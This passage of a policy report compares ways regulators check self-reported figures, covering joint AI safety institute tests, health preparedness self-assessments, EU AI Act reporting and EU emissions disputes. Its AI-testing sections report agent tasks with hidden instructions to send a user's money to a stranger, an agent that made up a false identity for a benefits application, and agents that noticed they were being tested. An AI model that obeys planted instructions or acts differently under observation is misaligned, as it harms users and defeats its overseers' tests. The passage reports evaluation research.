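For AI, a regulator could compare the accuracy each maker declares for its melanoma detector with the detector's score on a common set of photographs. If the differences came only from chance in the makers' choice of test data, some makers would overstate their detector's accuracy and others would understate it. The regulator would have more reason to be suspicious if the overstatement were largest among detectors that would otherwise just miss the pass mark.

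Frontier developers are a harder case because there are so few. Anthropic had a lot at stake when it judged that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, but one judgement can't establish a pattern. A regulator would need many such judgements, each recorded with what depended on it, such as a planned release.

### Governments test the same AI model

Government AI safety institutes have run three joint tests since 2024. They belong to a ten-member network, which they renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in late 2025. The institutes cared more about learning how to test than about the models' scores.

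In the pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same open model, Llama 3.1 405B, on the same public benchmarks. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives their results for school mathematics and for a reading test that includes unanswerable questions.

| Institute | Mathematics, share correct | Reading, F1 score | Method on the reading test |
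|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, then 96.2% after debugging | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8% | 73.3 | No examples, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4% | 82.7 | No examples, step-by-step reasoning, detailed instructions |

The F1 score combines precision and recall in one number. The gap in mathematics came from differences in how the institutes' software extracted answers and limited the length of the model's output. After the institutes compared code and transcripts, the gap between the highest and lowest scores shrank from 6.5 points to 1.6. If a regulator had set a pass mark of 90%, the same model would have failed in Singapore before the comparison and passed after it.

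Debugging could not close the gap in reading, because the gap came from deliberate choices. The American team had spent extra time writing instructions that suited the benchmark. Whether testers should do this depends on whether they want to find out what a model can do with help or how it performs with ordinary instructions.

None of the institutes was selling the model, so the 6.5-point gap also indicates how large a difference can be without cheating. If a regulator scores a product five points lower than its maker does, the gap alone is weak evidence that the maker cheated.

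The February 2025 test covered safeguards in ten languages, with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) compared human ratings with those of an AI model acting as judge. The ratings differed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and more than 5% in six of the ten languages. The most common reason was that an answer opened with a warning but then gave the harmful content, which the AI judge often accepted.

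In one set of 400 Japanese answers, human raters found 81 unacceptable, and the judge caught only 41 of them. It never rejected an answer the raters had accepted. The judge had nothing to gain from leniency, so one-sided errors alone don't prove self-interest. A reviewer also has to check what a judge stands to gain or lose.

French and English human raters also reached different verdicts on very similar answers about disabling copyright protection, because they disagreed about whether the details were specific enough to use. The Canadian team found that one copyright prompt no longer tested anything under Canadian law, because the copyright on T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* had expired there in 2016. So even when a prompt is translated perfectly, the activity it involves can be illegal in one country and harmless in another.

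### The newest joint test

The third test, in July 2025, examined AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues reviewed the network's work in November 2026 and found no later published exercise (*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, 2026).

Half of the test covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. In a typical task, the agent had to read a file containing a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the better of the two agents behaved safely in 33 to 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other in 14 to 35%.

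In UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, two AI judges rated the same transcripts as the human raters and disagreed with them in about 23% and 28% of cases on average. That is a large error compared with the gaps a regulator might want to measure. Some of it came from unclear criteria. Raters could not always agree on whether an agent had done anything wrong by sending personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. Human raters failed an agent that began a malicious task and then stopped to ask a question, while some of the AI judges passed it.

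The other half tested the hacking skills of two open models. The UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the tests, varying one setting at a time. Changing the agent's instructions, removing one of its tools or doubling the amount of text it could process made little difference. But raising one model's temperature, which controls how random its choices are, cut its average score on one benchmark by about 39%.

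Some tasks were faulty. In one, the instructions named "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", and Seah and colleagues blamed this mistake for four failures in ten attempts. Possible faults in the test environment appeared in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. The scores may therefore understate what the models could do, although a more capable model might have found a way round these faults.

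The result also depends on how testers count attempts. Each model tried every task ten times, and on one benchmark, one model solved 45 of the 79 tasks on some attempts but not others. A tester who counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds would count all 45, while one who averages the attempts would give only partial credit. For hacking, the first count may be a better measure of the danger, since an attacker who can retry needs only one success.

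These exercises differ from the Basel one in who did the testing. In the language test and the fraud half of the agent test, Singapore ran the main tests, and the other institutes mostly translated prompts and rated the answers. The results therefore show how raters in different countries read the same kind of transcript, but they are weaker evidence of whether each institute's own methods would have given the same answer. Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya or Canada had run a model in any of the three exercises. Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks, but Singapore's instruments scored them. The AI judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

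In 2026 the network completed its first guidance on good practice. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance covers how outside evaluators can make results comparable, including the settings for running a model and the criteria for scoring it. The network plans to focus its next guidance on agents.

### One benchmark, two scores

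The same issue arises with the most capable models. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, and 70.3% with the standard one. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes both figures from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup. Fable therefore leads on the standard setup, but Astra's adapted score is the highest of the three.

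The standard setup allows a fairer comparison of the two models because both work under the same conditions. But a regulator that wants to know whether a model has reached a dangerous capability should give more weight to the adapted score, since a determined user would also look for the setup that works best. If the threshold were 80%, Astra would cross it only with the adapted setup.

A developer will prefer the high score in its advertising, but when a high score would trigger costly safeguards, it has a reason to prefer the standard setup, which it can defend as neutral. A rule that refers only to "the score on the benchmark" lets the developer choose which setup to use. Regulators could instead require scores from both the standard and adapted setups, and a record of how much effort went into the adapted one.

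### What a shared case leaves out

A shared case can only include things that several implementers can assess. The Basel list covered less than a tenth of the banks' lending to companies, because it consisted mainly of large borrowers that many banks had in common. It did not include the size of each loan, so the Committee could not calculate the real effect on any bank's capital. For AI, a common set of mole photographs would leave out a particular clinic's patients and camera, and the doctor who decides whether to trust the result.

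Agreement also does not prove accuracy. The Basel Committee noted that the true risk of the loans was unknown and that two banks could report identical figures based on equally faulty estimates. The institutes' human raters are a better reference for AI judges, but they sometimes changed their verdicts when they saw the same answer again.

An agent can also get a good safety score because it lacks ability. In the fraud test, the weaker agent scored eight percentage points higher in Farsi than in English for handling sensitive information safely. The Canadian team concluded that this was because it was worse at carrying out harmful instructions in Farsi, and expected it to become less safe as its Farsi improved. A regulator that approved the agent based on that score would have to retest it after every update.

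The agents' tools were simulations, and some did not behave like the real ones. For example, a simulated search tool for the programming site GitHub rejected a common type of query, so agents got errors when they searched in their usual way. Simulated tools prevent real damage, but they also give an agent clues that it is in a test.

Some agents noticed that they were being tested. In English, the testers counted at least two cases for one agent and five for the other. One agent invented a false identity and used it in an application for a US Social Security number, while advising the user to use "such simulations responsibly and ethically". It may have complied only because it thought nothing was real, in which case the test made it look more dangerous than it is. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test would look safer than it is. Unlike the bank borrowers on the Committee's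 list, AI agents can change their behaviour in response to the exercise, and giving them all the same test does not remove this problem.

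## Can reviewers rely on what implementers report?

Much of what regulators know comes from reports by the bodies they supervise. Researchers have tested the reliability of such reports most thoroughly in global health. The International Health Regulations, a legally binding agreement among 196 countries, require each government to report every year on its ability to detect and contain dangerous outbreaks. A government may also invite an outside team to assess the same abilities, so researchers can compare the two sets of scores.

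### Two scores for the same country

The outside visits began in 2016, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. Several review panels had concluded that the self-assessments were not necessarily accurate, and only 60 countries had sent one in 2014 (Tsai and Turbat, 2020, *Is countries’ transparency associated with gaps between countries’ self and external evaluations*). In each visit, called a Joint External Evaluation, the host country first scores itself on the evaluators' form. Experts led by the World Health Organization (WHO) then spend a week reviewing those scores with national officials.

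*Estimating global public health security preparedness capacity* (Bishowkarma, Bell and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,445 pairs of scores from 93 countries between 2016 and 2023. Each pair consisted of a country's score for itself and outside evaluators' score for the same ability, such as laboratory testing, in the same year. Both assessments now use levels from 1 to 5, which the researchers multiplied by 20. On average, countries scored themselves 13 points higher than the outside evaluators did, or about two-thirds of a level.

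| Period | Outside evaluations | Self-assessment form | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–17 | 52 | Original questionnaire | 20 points |
| 2018–20 | 31 | First form with five levels | 8 points |
| 2021 to mid-2022 | 3 | Second form with five levels | Slightly wider |
| Mid-2022 to 2023 | 22 | Second form with five levels | 6 points |

In the last period, 25 of the 28 matched indicators no longer differed significantly. The other three concerned infection control, the tracking of hospital-acquired infections, and the national office that deals with WHO. New questions don't account for the whole improvement, because among the nine indicators that appeared in every edition, the number that differed significantly fell from seven to one.

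"Not significantly different" doesn't mean that the scores were the same, because with only 22 evaluations a moderate gap on a single indicator could easily go undetected. The average gap would also be 6 points if three countries in ten rated themselves a full level too high and the other seven gave exactly the same scores as the outsiders.

### Better forms or more honest governments?

The largest improvement came when WHO changed the questionnaire. The original listed 256 attributes, such as having a particular plan or procedure, and gave countries a percentage. The 2018 version replaced this with five levels, each with attributes a country must have to reach it.

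Suppose an ability has ten attributes, two for each level, and a country lacks only one, at level 2. Under the old method it would score 90%. If it must complete each level before moving to the next, it stays at level 1 and scores 20%. A government's reported score could therefore fall sharply even if its reporting were no more honest than before.

An earlier WHO analysis cited by Bishowkarma and colleagues found that the gap fell from 18 points in 2017 to half a point in 2018. It seems unlikely that governments everywhere became candid within a year. But WHO also revised the evaluators' form in 2018, so we can't separate the effects of the two revisions from these figures.

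Bishowkarma and colleagues attribute the remaining gap partly to the bias of self-reporting and partly to different standards. An official may give credit for an emergency plan because it exists, while an outside expert wants to see that it works. The self-assessment form can also be less demanding. Razavi, Collins and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating implementation of International Health Regulations core capacities*, matched 23 of the 24 indicators on the 2018 form to the evaluators' indicators, but in ten cases the evaluators' form required more detail. For example, the self-assessment form had one indicator for emergency communication, while the evaluators' form had five, including one on dealing with misinformation.

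There are reasons to treat the good news with caution. Bishowkarma and colleagues work for WHO, which designed both forms. Different countries invited evaluators in each period, and in Europe the scores agreed less in recent editions than in earlier ones. The study could also use a country's self-scores only from years when it had outside evaluators, and its officials may have been more careful than usual in those years.

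The two scores differed most for countries in the middle of the scale, between 40 and 80 points. This is partly because the researchers placed each country by the average of its two scores. A country that gave itself 100 and received 40 from the outsiders would average 70, in the middle. Two scores can average above 80 only if both are above 60, so they must be less than 40 points apart.

### Does openness make countries more accurate?

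Tsai and Turbat tested whether governments in more open societies report more accurately, on the theory that journalists and citizens would expose inflated scores. They compared 74 countries' self-scores from 2016 and 2017 with outside scores, and used Freedom House's civil liberties ratings to measure transparency.

The raw figures showed the opposite pattern. When Tsai and Turbat used the 2016 self-scores, free countries made up 30% of those with a large gap and only about 6% of those with a small one. But when they analysed civil liberties together with the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy, countries with higher development had roughly three times the odds of a large gap, and civil liberties had no significant effect.

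Their explanation is that richer countries have many experts of their own, who may disagree with the evaluators about what a standard requires. Poor countries scored low on both assessments, so their two scores could not differ much. The explanation is plausible, but the study did not measure experts' opinions.

Tsai and Turbat also noticed a U-shaped pattern, with large gaps more common in both the freest and the least free countries. Some countries with few civil liberties gave themselves 100 on more than 80% of the items year after year, despite low development and few doctors and nurses. The statistical model had a single term for civil liberties, which can't capture a U-shape because the two ends cancel out, so the lack of a significant effect is weak evidence that transparency doesn't matter.

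A large gap alone is weak evidence of self-interest, as it was in the joint AI tests. Consistently perfect scores from a country with few resources are a better reason to investigate.

Self-scores are more reliable for ranking countries than for deciding which have reached a standard. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2022) compared self-scores and outside scores of 96 countries' core capacities under the International Health Regulations. The two had a correlation of 0.92, but the outside scores were lower. Banks rating the same borrowers showed a similar pattern. A regulator could use self-reports to choose whom to inspect first, but not to decide who passes.

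Even when both scores agree, they may not predict performance. *Learning from COVID-19* (2025), a systematic review, concluded that countries with high self-scores did not necessarily manage the pandemic well. Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer (2023), in *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?*, question whether comparisons with death rates can prove the scores invalid. For example, a country with good surveillance may record more of its deaths and so look worse. *Analyzing self-evaluation capacity scores related to infectious disease control* cites research on 2010 to 2016 that did link a 10% rise in scores to 14 to 20% fewer disease events that crossed borders.

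### What makes reports comparable

The health data give the most direct support for a fixed form with defined terms. If a regulator asks the makers of recruitment tools whether a person oversees the system, nearly all will answer yes. If it asks what share of the tool's rejections staff reviewed last month, and how many they reversed, the answers will differ meaningfully. The regulator still has to define "reviewed", because one company may count glancing at a list while another counts only reading the application.

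Evidence lets a reviewer check an answer without repeating the work. For the recruitment tool, the evidence could be the log of reversed decisions. A common date matters because systems change and late reports leave gaps in a comparison, as they did in the marine review. Publication lets competitors, journalists and applicants notice an implausible figure.

A later outside check measures how far off the reports are and in which direction, and it can show which questions need rewriting. In the early years of health self-assessments, countries scored themselves on infection control more than 20 points higher than outside evaluators did. WHO later split the topic into separate indicators, and the gap narrowed but remained significant.

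The table applies these features to four reporting duties under the AI Act and to the voluntary Hiroshima reports, which AI companies and other organisations publish under a G7 scheme.

| Report | Fixed form | Defined terms | Evidence | Timing | Published | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and budgets of national authorities | No | No | Not required | Every two years | Not required | Discussion by the European AI Board |
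| National fines | None in the Act | Partly | Not required | Yearly | Not required | Courts, if a company appeals |
| Serious incidents | Draft | Partly | Provider's investigation | Within days | Not required | National authority |
| Monitoring plans | Voluntary template due in 2027 | Partly | Provider's records | No common date | Not required | Inspectors |
| Hiroshima reports | Yes, with mostly open questions | Few | Optional links | Yearly | In full | None on substance |

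### Reports on staff and fines

Governments had to report on the money and staff of their AI authorities by 2 August 2025 and must do so every two years after that. Each report must include the government's own assessment of whether these resources are adequate. According to the European Commission's page on Article 70, the Commission passes the reports to the European AI Board, which may make recommendations.

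The European Commission's *National implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a letter sent to governments five weeks before the deadline, contains detailed questions about how each country chose its authorities. Its only sentence on resources requests a report on their status "with an assessment of their adequacy". The letter provides no table to fill in and no unit for counting staff.

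One country could therefore report "ten" for ten full-time AI specialists, and another could report "ten" for ten product inspectors who each spend an hour a week on AI. The Commission could easily fix this by asking for full-time equivalents, the budget for AI supervision, and the number of staff who can test a system themselves. The first round also came too early for many governments, since most had not yet named their authorities and had little to count.

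Fines are easier to compare because they are in euros. Article 99 requires each country to report its fines and any related court cases annually. But a total is hard to interpret without the number of inspections. If one country issued no fines after 200 inspections and another issued none after two, their reports would look the same.

### Reports of serious incidents

Under Article 73 of the AI Act, a provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. The provider has 15 days from learning of the incident, or less if someone has died. The amended Act, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure,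 a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

The European Commission's draft form, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has separate fields for the dates when the incident happened, when the provider detected it and when the provider realised it had to report it. Reviewers can use these dates to see which companies are slow. The form also has fields for the software version and the estimated number of users affected. A final report must describe possible root causes and say whether the provider has reviewed its risk assessment.

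Other parts of the form would be harder to compare. The provider describes the incident and its likely cause in free text. The tick-boxes read "Harm to a person's health" and "Harm to property", without the word "serious", so two companies could differ on when to tick them. The form has no field for how often people use the system, so five incidents in a thousand uses would look the same as five in ten million.

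The provider also decides whether an incident is reportable. If a recruitment tool ranks women lower than equally qualified men, the provider must in effect conclude that somebody broke equality law before it files a report. A company that reports nothing may have a good system, or it may be reading the definition narrowly. The European Commission's draft guidance offers definitions and examples, and the Commission says it has sought alignment with the OECD's work on AI incidents.

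Reviewers will also find reports of similar failures in different systems. Article 73 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, limits reports on AI medical devices to breaches of fundamental rights, because device law has its own system for reporting injuries. If a melanoma detector misses a cancer, the failure would be reported under device law, but if it discriminates against patients with dark skin, that could be reported under the AI Act. According to Digital Policy Alert, the Commission published a separate reporting form in November 2025 for providers of the most capable general-purpose models.

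At the end of the form, submitters affirm that the information is correct to the best of their knowledge. Under a disclaimer above this, the report is not a conclusion that its content is complete or accurate, or that the system caused the incident. The disclaimer probably makes companies more willing to report early, but it also means that reviewers should treat the reports as leads to investigate. Article 73 helps them by requiring the provider to inform the authorities before altering the system in ways that could affect the investigation.

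Reviewers have few reports to compare so far. Digital Policy Alert dates the incident and monitoring duties for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2026, two years before the requirements for the systems themselves. On that timetable, makers would have to report failures before they have to meet the accuracy requirement. This order is odd, but it could give the Commission a record of how often systems failed before the requirements applied, which the Act doesn't otherwise provide.

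### Plans for monitoring after sale

A monitoring plan describes how a provider will collect and review experience with its system once customers use it, so that it can correct faults.

Now that no template is mandatory, a plan can look thorough but contain little about performance. One maker of melanoma detectors might promise to "review user feedback regularly", while a competitor commits to comparing 500 results a month with biopsies and withdrawing any version that misses more than one melanoma in ten. An inspector can hold the second company to its promise. But to compare the two companies, the inspector would need to know what each has found and changed, which a plan written before the product goes on sale can't contain.

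### The first Hiroshima reports

The G7 started the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023 and agreed a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched the code's reporting framework in February 2025 and runs it. The framework has 39 questions in seven sections, which cover risk assessment, security, transparency, internal governance, the labelling of AI content, safety research and benefits to society.

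The first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) analysed the 24 that had arrived by late November 2025. Nine came from Japan and seven from the United States, and 18 of the organisations had at least 250 employees. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations that helped develop the framework submitted a report.

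The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one focused on its models. Some answered as developers and others as users of AI. About a third relied heavily on links to other documents, which their owners can change or delete.

Many of the questions had the form "Does your organisation do X?", and companies answered them in general terms. For example, they said they had privacy policies but gave little detail about how they kept personal information out of training data. Most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned. Companies described safety tests but rarely gave error rates or benchmark results, so the reports are a better guide to which topics companies consider important than to how well their safeguards work.

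The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* states that OECD staff will not assess or verify the substance of reports. They check only that the organisation is eligible, that it has answered every question and that the links work. Organisations must attest that their information is accurate, and the OECD may remove one that provided false information or acted against its report. Because the OECD does not verify the substance, it would have to learn of such a case from somebody else.

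The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* found that participants strongly opposed any ranking of the reports because it could penalise honesty and discourage others from taking part. That fear is reasonable in a voluntary scheme, where a company that admits a weakness looks worse than one that stays silent. It is a poor reason not to compare reports in a mandatory scheme, where staying silent would breach the rules.

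Version 2.0, which the OECD launched in May 2026, is more structured and has different questions for model developers, application developers and users. More than 50 organisations had pledged to complete it, according to the OECD (2026). The next analysis will cover reports submitted by 1 September 2026. The new form should make reports easier to compare, but it still includes no outside check of the answers.

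### What reporting costs, and whether it changes anything

In Sierra Leone, officials responsible for human health, animal health, the environment and national security spend two or three days a year agreeing on the country's self-assessment scores. *Improving global health security through implementation of the National Action Plan* describes how small groups discuss the evidence for each score, then present the score to everyone for approval. Outside evaluations are harder to arrange because they need funding, a willing government and a team of foreign experts. In 2021, 184 countries submitted a self-assessment, but only three hosted evaluators between January 2021 and June 2022, during the pandemic.

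Reviewers can check reports more cheaply by reading documents. *Pandemic Preparedness* (2025) compared the 2023 self-scores of countries in the Americas with their written pandemic plans. The self-scores were generally higher, although Argentina's plan sometimes scored higher than its self-report. Reviewers can ask a country about an ability missing from its plan, though the omission doesn't prove that the country lacks it.

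The Hiroshima reports suggest that a flexible format can create work for small companies, although legislators often assume it saves them work. Bogen and colleagues heard that open questions could deter companies because they had to spend time deciding what to include and how to present it. Some small firms also could not answer questions about models they had bought from others. A short form with questions for each type of company would probably take them less work than open questions. Short forms may also save work on monitoring plans, which small providers may end up paying lawyers to design.

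Companies can learn which answers look good on a fixed form and give them without changing anything. Bogen and colleagues warn that observers and participants may come to see the Hiroshima reports as another compliance effort or a public relations exercise. Several participants did say that writing a report had clarified responsibilities and improved communication between their technical, legal and executive teams. These self-reported benefits are evidence of better coordination but not of safer products.

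A regulator can make empty answers harder to give by asking for evidence of past decisions. Instead of "Do you monitor your system?", which a company can answer with a yes, it can ask "When did monitoring last lead you to change the system, and what did you change?" The company must then give a date and a software version, which an inspector can compare with its incident reports. A company that has reported six incidents but can't name a single change would have to explain why.

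Health evaluators visit only countries whose governments invite them, so a government that expects a poor result can avoid evaluation. Market surveillance authorities can inspect providers without an invitation, so they could pick some at random each year. They could then estimate how inaccurate the other providers' reports are likely to be, and no provider could be sure of avoiding inspection.

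## What can a reviewer do about a definition that fails?

A reviewer that finds a weak definition can do only what legislators have authorised. Its powers may range from publishing the finding to taking the decision away from the implementer.

| Power | Example | What the implementer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Publish | US officials map state school pass marks onto one national test | Keep its definition and accept the publicity |
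| Advise | The 2014 review of marine definitions | Ignore the advice |
| Sue | The Commission takes a country to the Court of Justice | Keep its definition until the judgment |
| Reject | The Commission turns down a national emissions plan | Submit another plan |
| Replace | The Commission writes common specifications when AI standards fall short | Follow them or prove that its own solution is equivalent |
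| Take the decision away | The EU sets one emissions total for all countries | Argue for a different law |

Stronger powers do not always bring faster corrections. Oklahoma restored its school pass marks about a year after reporters uncovered the change, without an order from any regulator, while Estonia took four and a half years to produce an emissions plan that the Commission would accept. Some tools fall between two rows. The output floor, for example, lets banks keep their own models but limits how much they gain from them.

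### Poland, Estonia and the price of carbon

Since 2005 the EU has required power stations and large factories to hold a permit, called an allowance, for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Companies can trade the permits, so the price depends on how many exist. At first each government set its own total in a national allocation plan, and there was no overall EU total. For 2008 to 2012, each government had to give away at least 90% of its permits.

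A generous total therefore helped a country's own industry. It also added permits to a market all the countries shared, which lowered the price and weakened the incentive in every country to cut emissions.

The 2003 directive behind the scheme listed twelve criteria for the plans. One barred countries from handing out more permits than were "likely to be needed", a phrase about as vague as "appropriate accuracy". The Commission had three months to reject all or part of a plan, and had to give reasons.

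Poland sent in its plan on 30 June 2006 and asked for 284.6 million tonnes a year. The Commission found the plan incomplete, and Poland sent its last answers in January 2007. On 26 March the Commission ordered a cut of 76.1 million tonnes, or 26.7%, to 208.5 million. At an illustrative price of €15 a permit, the cut was worth about €5.7 billion to Polish industry over five years. In May the Commission cut Estonia's annual total to 12.7 million tonnes, 47.8% less than Estonia had proposed, according to a European Commission press release (2007).

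The Commission had calculated these figures with the same method for every country, using the plants' verified emissions and growth forecasts based on national statistics. It treated any higher total as incompatible with the directive. This resembles the common scale in water law, except that here the reviewer also ordered the countries to adopt the result.

### Why the Commission lost

Both countries sued, and on 23 September 2009 the EU's Court of First Instance annulled both decisions. The United Kingdom had intervened on the Commission's side, warning that a defeat would flood the market with permits and have "dire" consequences, according to Landmark Chambers' *European Court of First Instance gives rulings on EU Emissions Trading*. Five more countries had similar cases pending.

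According to InforMEA, a UN-backed database of environmental law, the court ruled that each country alone could draw up its plan and fix its total. The Commission could compare the plan with the criteria and reject it, but it had to explain what was wrong, and doubts about the reliability of a country's data were not enough. The court did not find that Poland's total was right.

The Commission appealed and lost again in *European Commission v Republic of Poland* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2012). The judges found that the Commission was wrong to replace Poland's data with its own without first testing Poland's data against the criteria, and wrong to set a maximum total itself.

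The Commission's best argument was that equal treatment required the same data source and period for every country. If each country could choose its own data and forecasts, those with optimistic forecasts would get more permits. The Court of Justice of the European Union answered that equal treatment could not change the division of powers in the directive. It said that different data and methods reflected the countries' room for manoeuvre. The Commission could still treat countries equally by examining each plan with the same care.

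The Commission also argued that a narrow power of review would defeat the purpose of the scheme. The judges accepted, for the sake of argument, that the Commission's approach might cut emissions more effectively. But legislators had given the Commission a power to check conformity, "not a power to substitute or to harmonise", and only legislators could change that.

The judgment still left the Commission several options. It could ask a country to justify its figures, or itself prove that they did not meet the criteria. It could compare plans against its own method to find suspicious ones. It could also tell a country which changes it would accept, provided it did not make a maximum total binding. So the Commission could have written "we will not object to a plan of 208.5 million tonnes", but not "the total shall not exceed 208.5 million tonnes".

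The choice between the two wordings determines who has to make the case. Under the first, Poland could come back with a figure of 230 million tonnes and better evidence, and the Commission would have to examine it, whereas under the second Poland would already be in breach.

### The same total, three years later

The 2009 rulings did not bring the original plans back into force. The next day, Stavros Dimas, the environment commissioner, said that neither country could issue more permits than the EU's registry already held for it. In the European Commission's *Emission Trading System* (2009), Dimas added that both countries' 2008 emissions were close to what the Commission had expected. He was defending the Commission's estimate, but the emissions figures came from verified reports.

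On 11 December 2009 the Commission rejected both plans again, mainly because the totals were too high. This time it did not state which changes it would accept. Poland sent a new plan on 9 April 2010, and the Commission cleared it ten days later. EUbusiness' *EU greenlights Polish CO2 emissions allocation plan* (2010) gives the new total as 208.5 million tonnes, the same as in the annulled decision. The only change from the earlier version concerned technical rules for permits held in reserve.

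Estonia took longer to get its plan approved. It submitted a second plan in February 2011, which the Commission rejected in April, again chiefly because of the total, according to Mondo Visione's *Emissions Trading* (2011). Estonia then lowered the total and won approval on 5 December 2011, almost four years into the five-year plan, according to MLex's *EC Statement* (2011). The Court of Justice did not settle the extent of the Commission's powers until March 2012, nine months before the period ended.

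Five months before the first rulings, the European Parliament and Council adopted *Directive 2009/29/EC* (2009), which took the decision away from the countries by replacing national totals with one EU-wide total from 2013. It cites a 2007 review that found a more harmonised system "imperative", partly to avoid distorting competition. The litigation therefore did not cause the change, but it showed why the change was useful.

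The European Commission's *Commission Decision* on the calculation based the new total on the average number of permits issued under the old national plans, 2,033 million a year. The total then fell by 1.74% of that base, about 35 million permits, each year. Because the law counted the reductions from 2010, the 2013 total was about 1,927 million before adjustments for new sectors. If Poland had kept its original plan, the 2013 total would have been about 72 million higher. A weak definition can thus still affect the result after the body that wrote it loses the power to do so, if the new rule takes it as a starting point.

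The EU removed the differences between national totals by setting a single one, but this did not guarantee a strict limit. By 2013 the market had a surplus of about two billion permits, largely because the recession had cut emissions and companies had used cheap foreign credits. The total was still too high to keep the price up.

### Wording a reviewer's mandate

The Polish case suggests four things that a law should settle before anyone reviews a definition.

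- **Whose data count.** The 2003 directive did not let the Commission's figures override a country's. A law on melanoma detectors could state that the regulator's test on its own photographs prevails over the maker's.
- **Whether the reviewer may set the number.** "May reject" does not include "may replace". If legislators want the reviewer to supply a pass mark, they have to write that down and state the criteria for choosing it.
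- **What applies in the meantime.** Under the directive, a country could not make its final allocation until the Commission had accepted the changes, so delay gave Poland a reason to settle. If a weak definition stays in force during the dispute, delay benefits its author.
- **When the exchange ends.** Nothing in the directive stopped Estonia from sending plan after plan. A law could let the reviewer impose a definition after a second failure.

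A mandate with all four features would give the reviewer a lot of power, and the reviewer can be wrong too. This makes the duty to give reasons more important, because it lets a court check whether the reviewer examined the implementer's evidence before overriding the implementer.

### Providers who classify their own systems

The AI Act gives different powers over different implementers. Article 80 covers providers who decide that the high-risk rules do not apply to them.

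A system on the Act's list of high-risk uses is exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task or a preparatory one. The provider makes that judgement and must document it. The provider of a tool that ranks job applicants might argue that the tool only prepares a recruiter's decision. But a listed system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates their personal characteristics, is always high-risk. A tool that scores applicants on their reliability or performance would almost certainly be profiling them.

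If a market surveillance authority suspects that a system is misclassified, it evaluates the system against the Act's conditions and the Commission's guidelines. If it finds the system high-risk, it orders the provider to comply and sets a deadline. A provider faces a fine if it misses the deadline or if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules.

In effect, the authority replaces the provider's classification with its own, which the Commission could not do with Poland's total. The Act allows this because it sets out the conditions for classification. An authority that objected only to the provider's accuracy pass mark would have to show that the mark fell short of "appropriate", and it would have much less text to rely on. Article 80 will also have little effect before December 2027, when the high-risk duties begin for the listed uses.

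### Assessors who should not be assessing

Under Article 37, the Commission investigates when there is reason to doubt a notified body's competence. The country that authorised the body must give the Commission the relevant information. If the Commission concludes that the body no longer qualifies, it asks that country to act. If the country does not, the Commission can itself suspend, restrict or withdraw the authorisation.

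Article 37 is the clearest example in the Act of a power that grows when an implementer fails to respond. The emissions directive had no such final step. If a notified body approved facial recognition systems after reading only the makers' summaries, Article 37 would prevent its home country from protecting it indefinitely by promising to look into the matter.

However, the article sets no deadline for the country's answer. It also concerns the body's competence and conduct, not how strict each certificate is, so a competent body that always accepts the lowest defensible pass mark might never give the Commission grounds to intervene.

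### An exam marker in two countries

Articles 79 and 81 set out the Act's procedure for disputes between national authorities. The deadlines given here are from the Act as adopted in 2024.

Suppose a Spanish company sells a system that marks handwritten mathematics exams to schools in Spain and Finland. The system agrees with experienced teachers on 95% of answers, above the 90% minimum the company set. The Finnish authority tests it separately on answers from pupils with dyslexia, finds agreement of only 78%, and concludes that the accuracy is not "appropriate". The Spanish authority has examined the same system and considers the overall figure good enough.

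| Date in 2028 | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 March | Finland completes its evaluation and orders the company to correct the system |
| 22 March | The longest period that Finland may allow, 15 working days, runs out |
| 3 April | Finland provisionally bans the system and notifies the Commission and the other countries |
| 20 June | Spain objects |
| 3 July | The three months for objections end |
| 3 October | The Commission's deadline for a decision, six months after the notification |

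After Spain's objection, the Commission consults Finland and the company and evaluates the ban. If it finds the ban justified, every country must take appropriate measures against the system, such as withdrawing it from sale. If not, Finland must lift the ban. In the meantime schools hold their summer exams, and pupils with dyslexia may get less reliable marks in Spain than in Finland.

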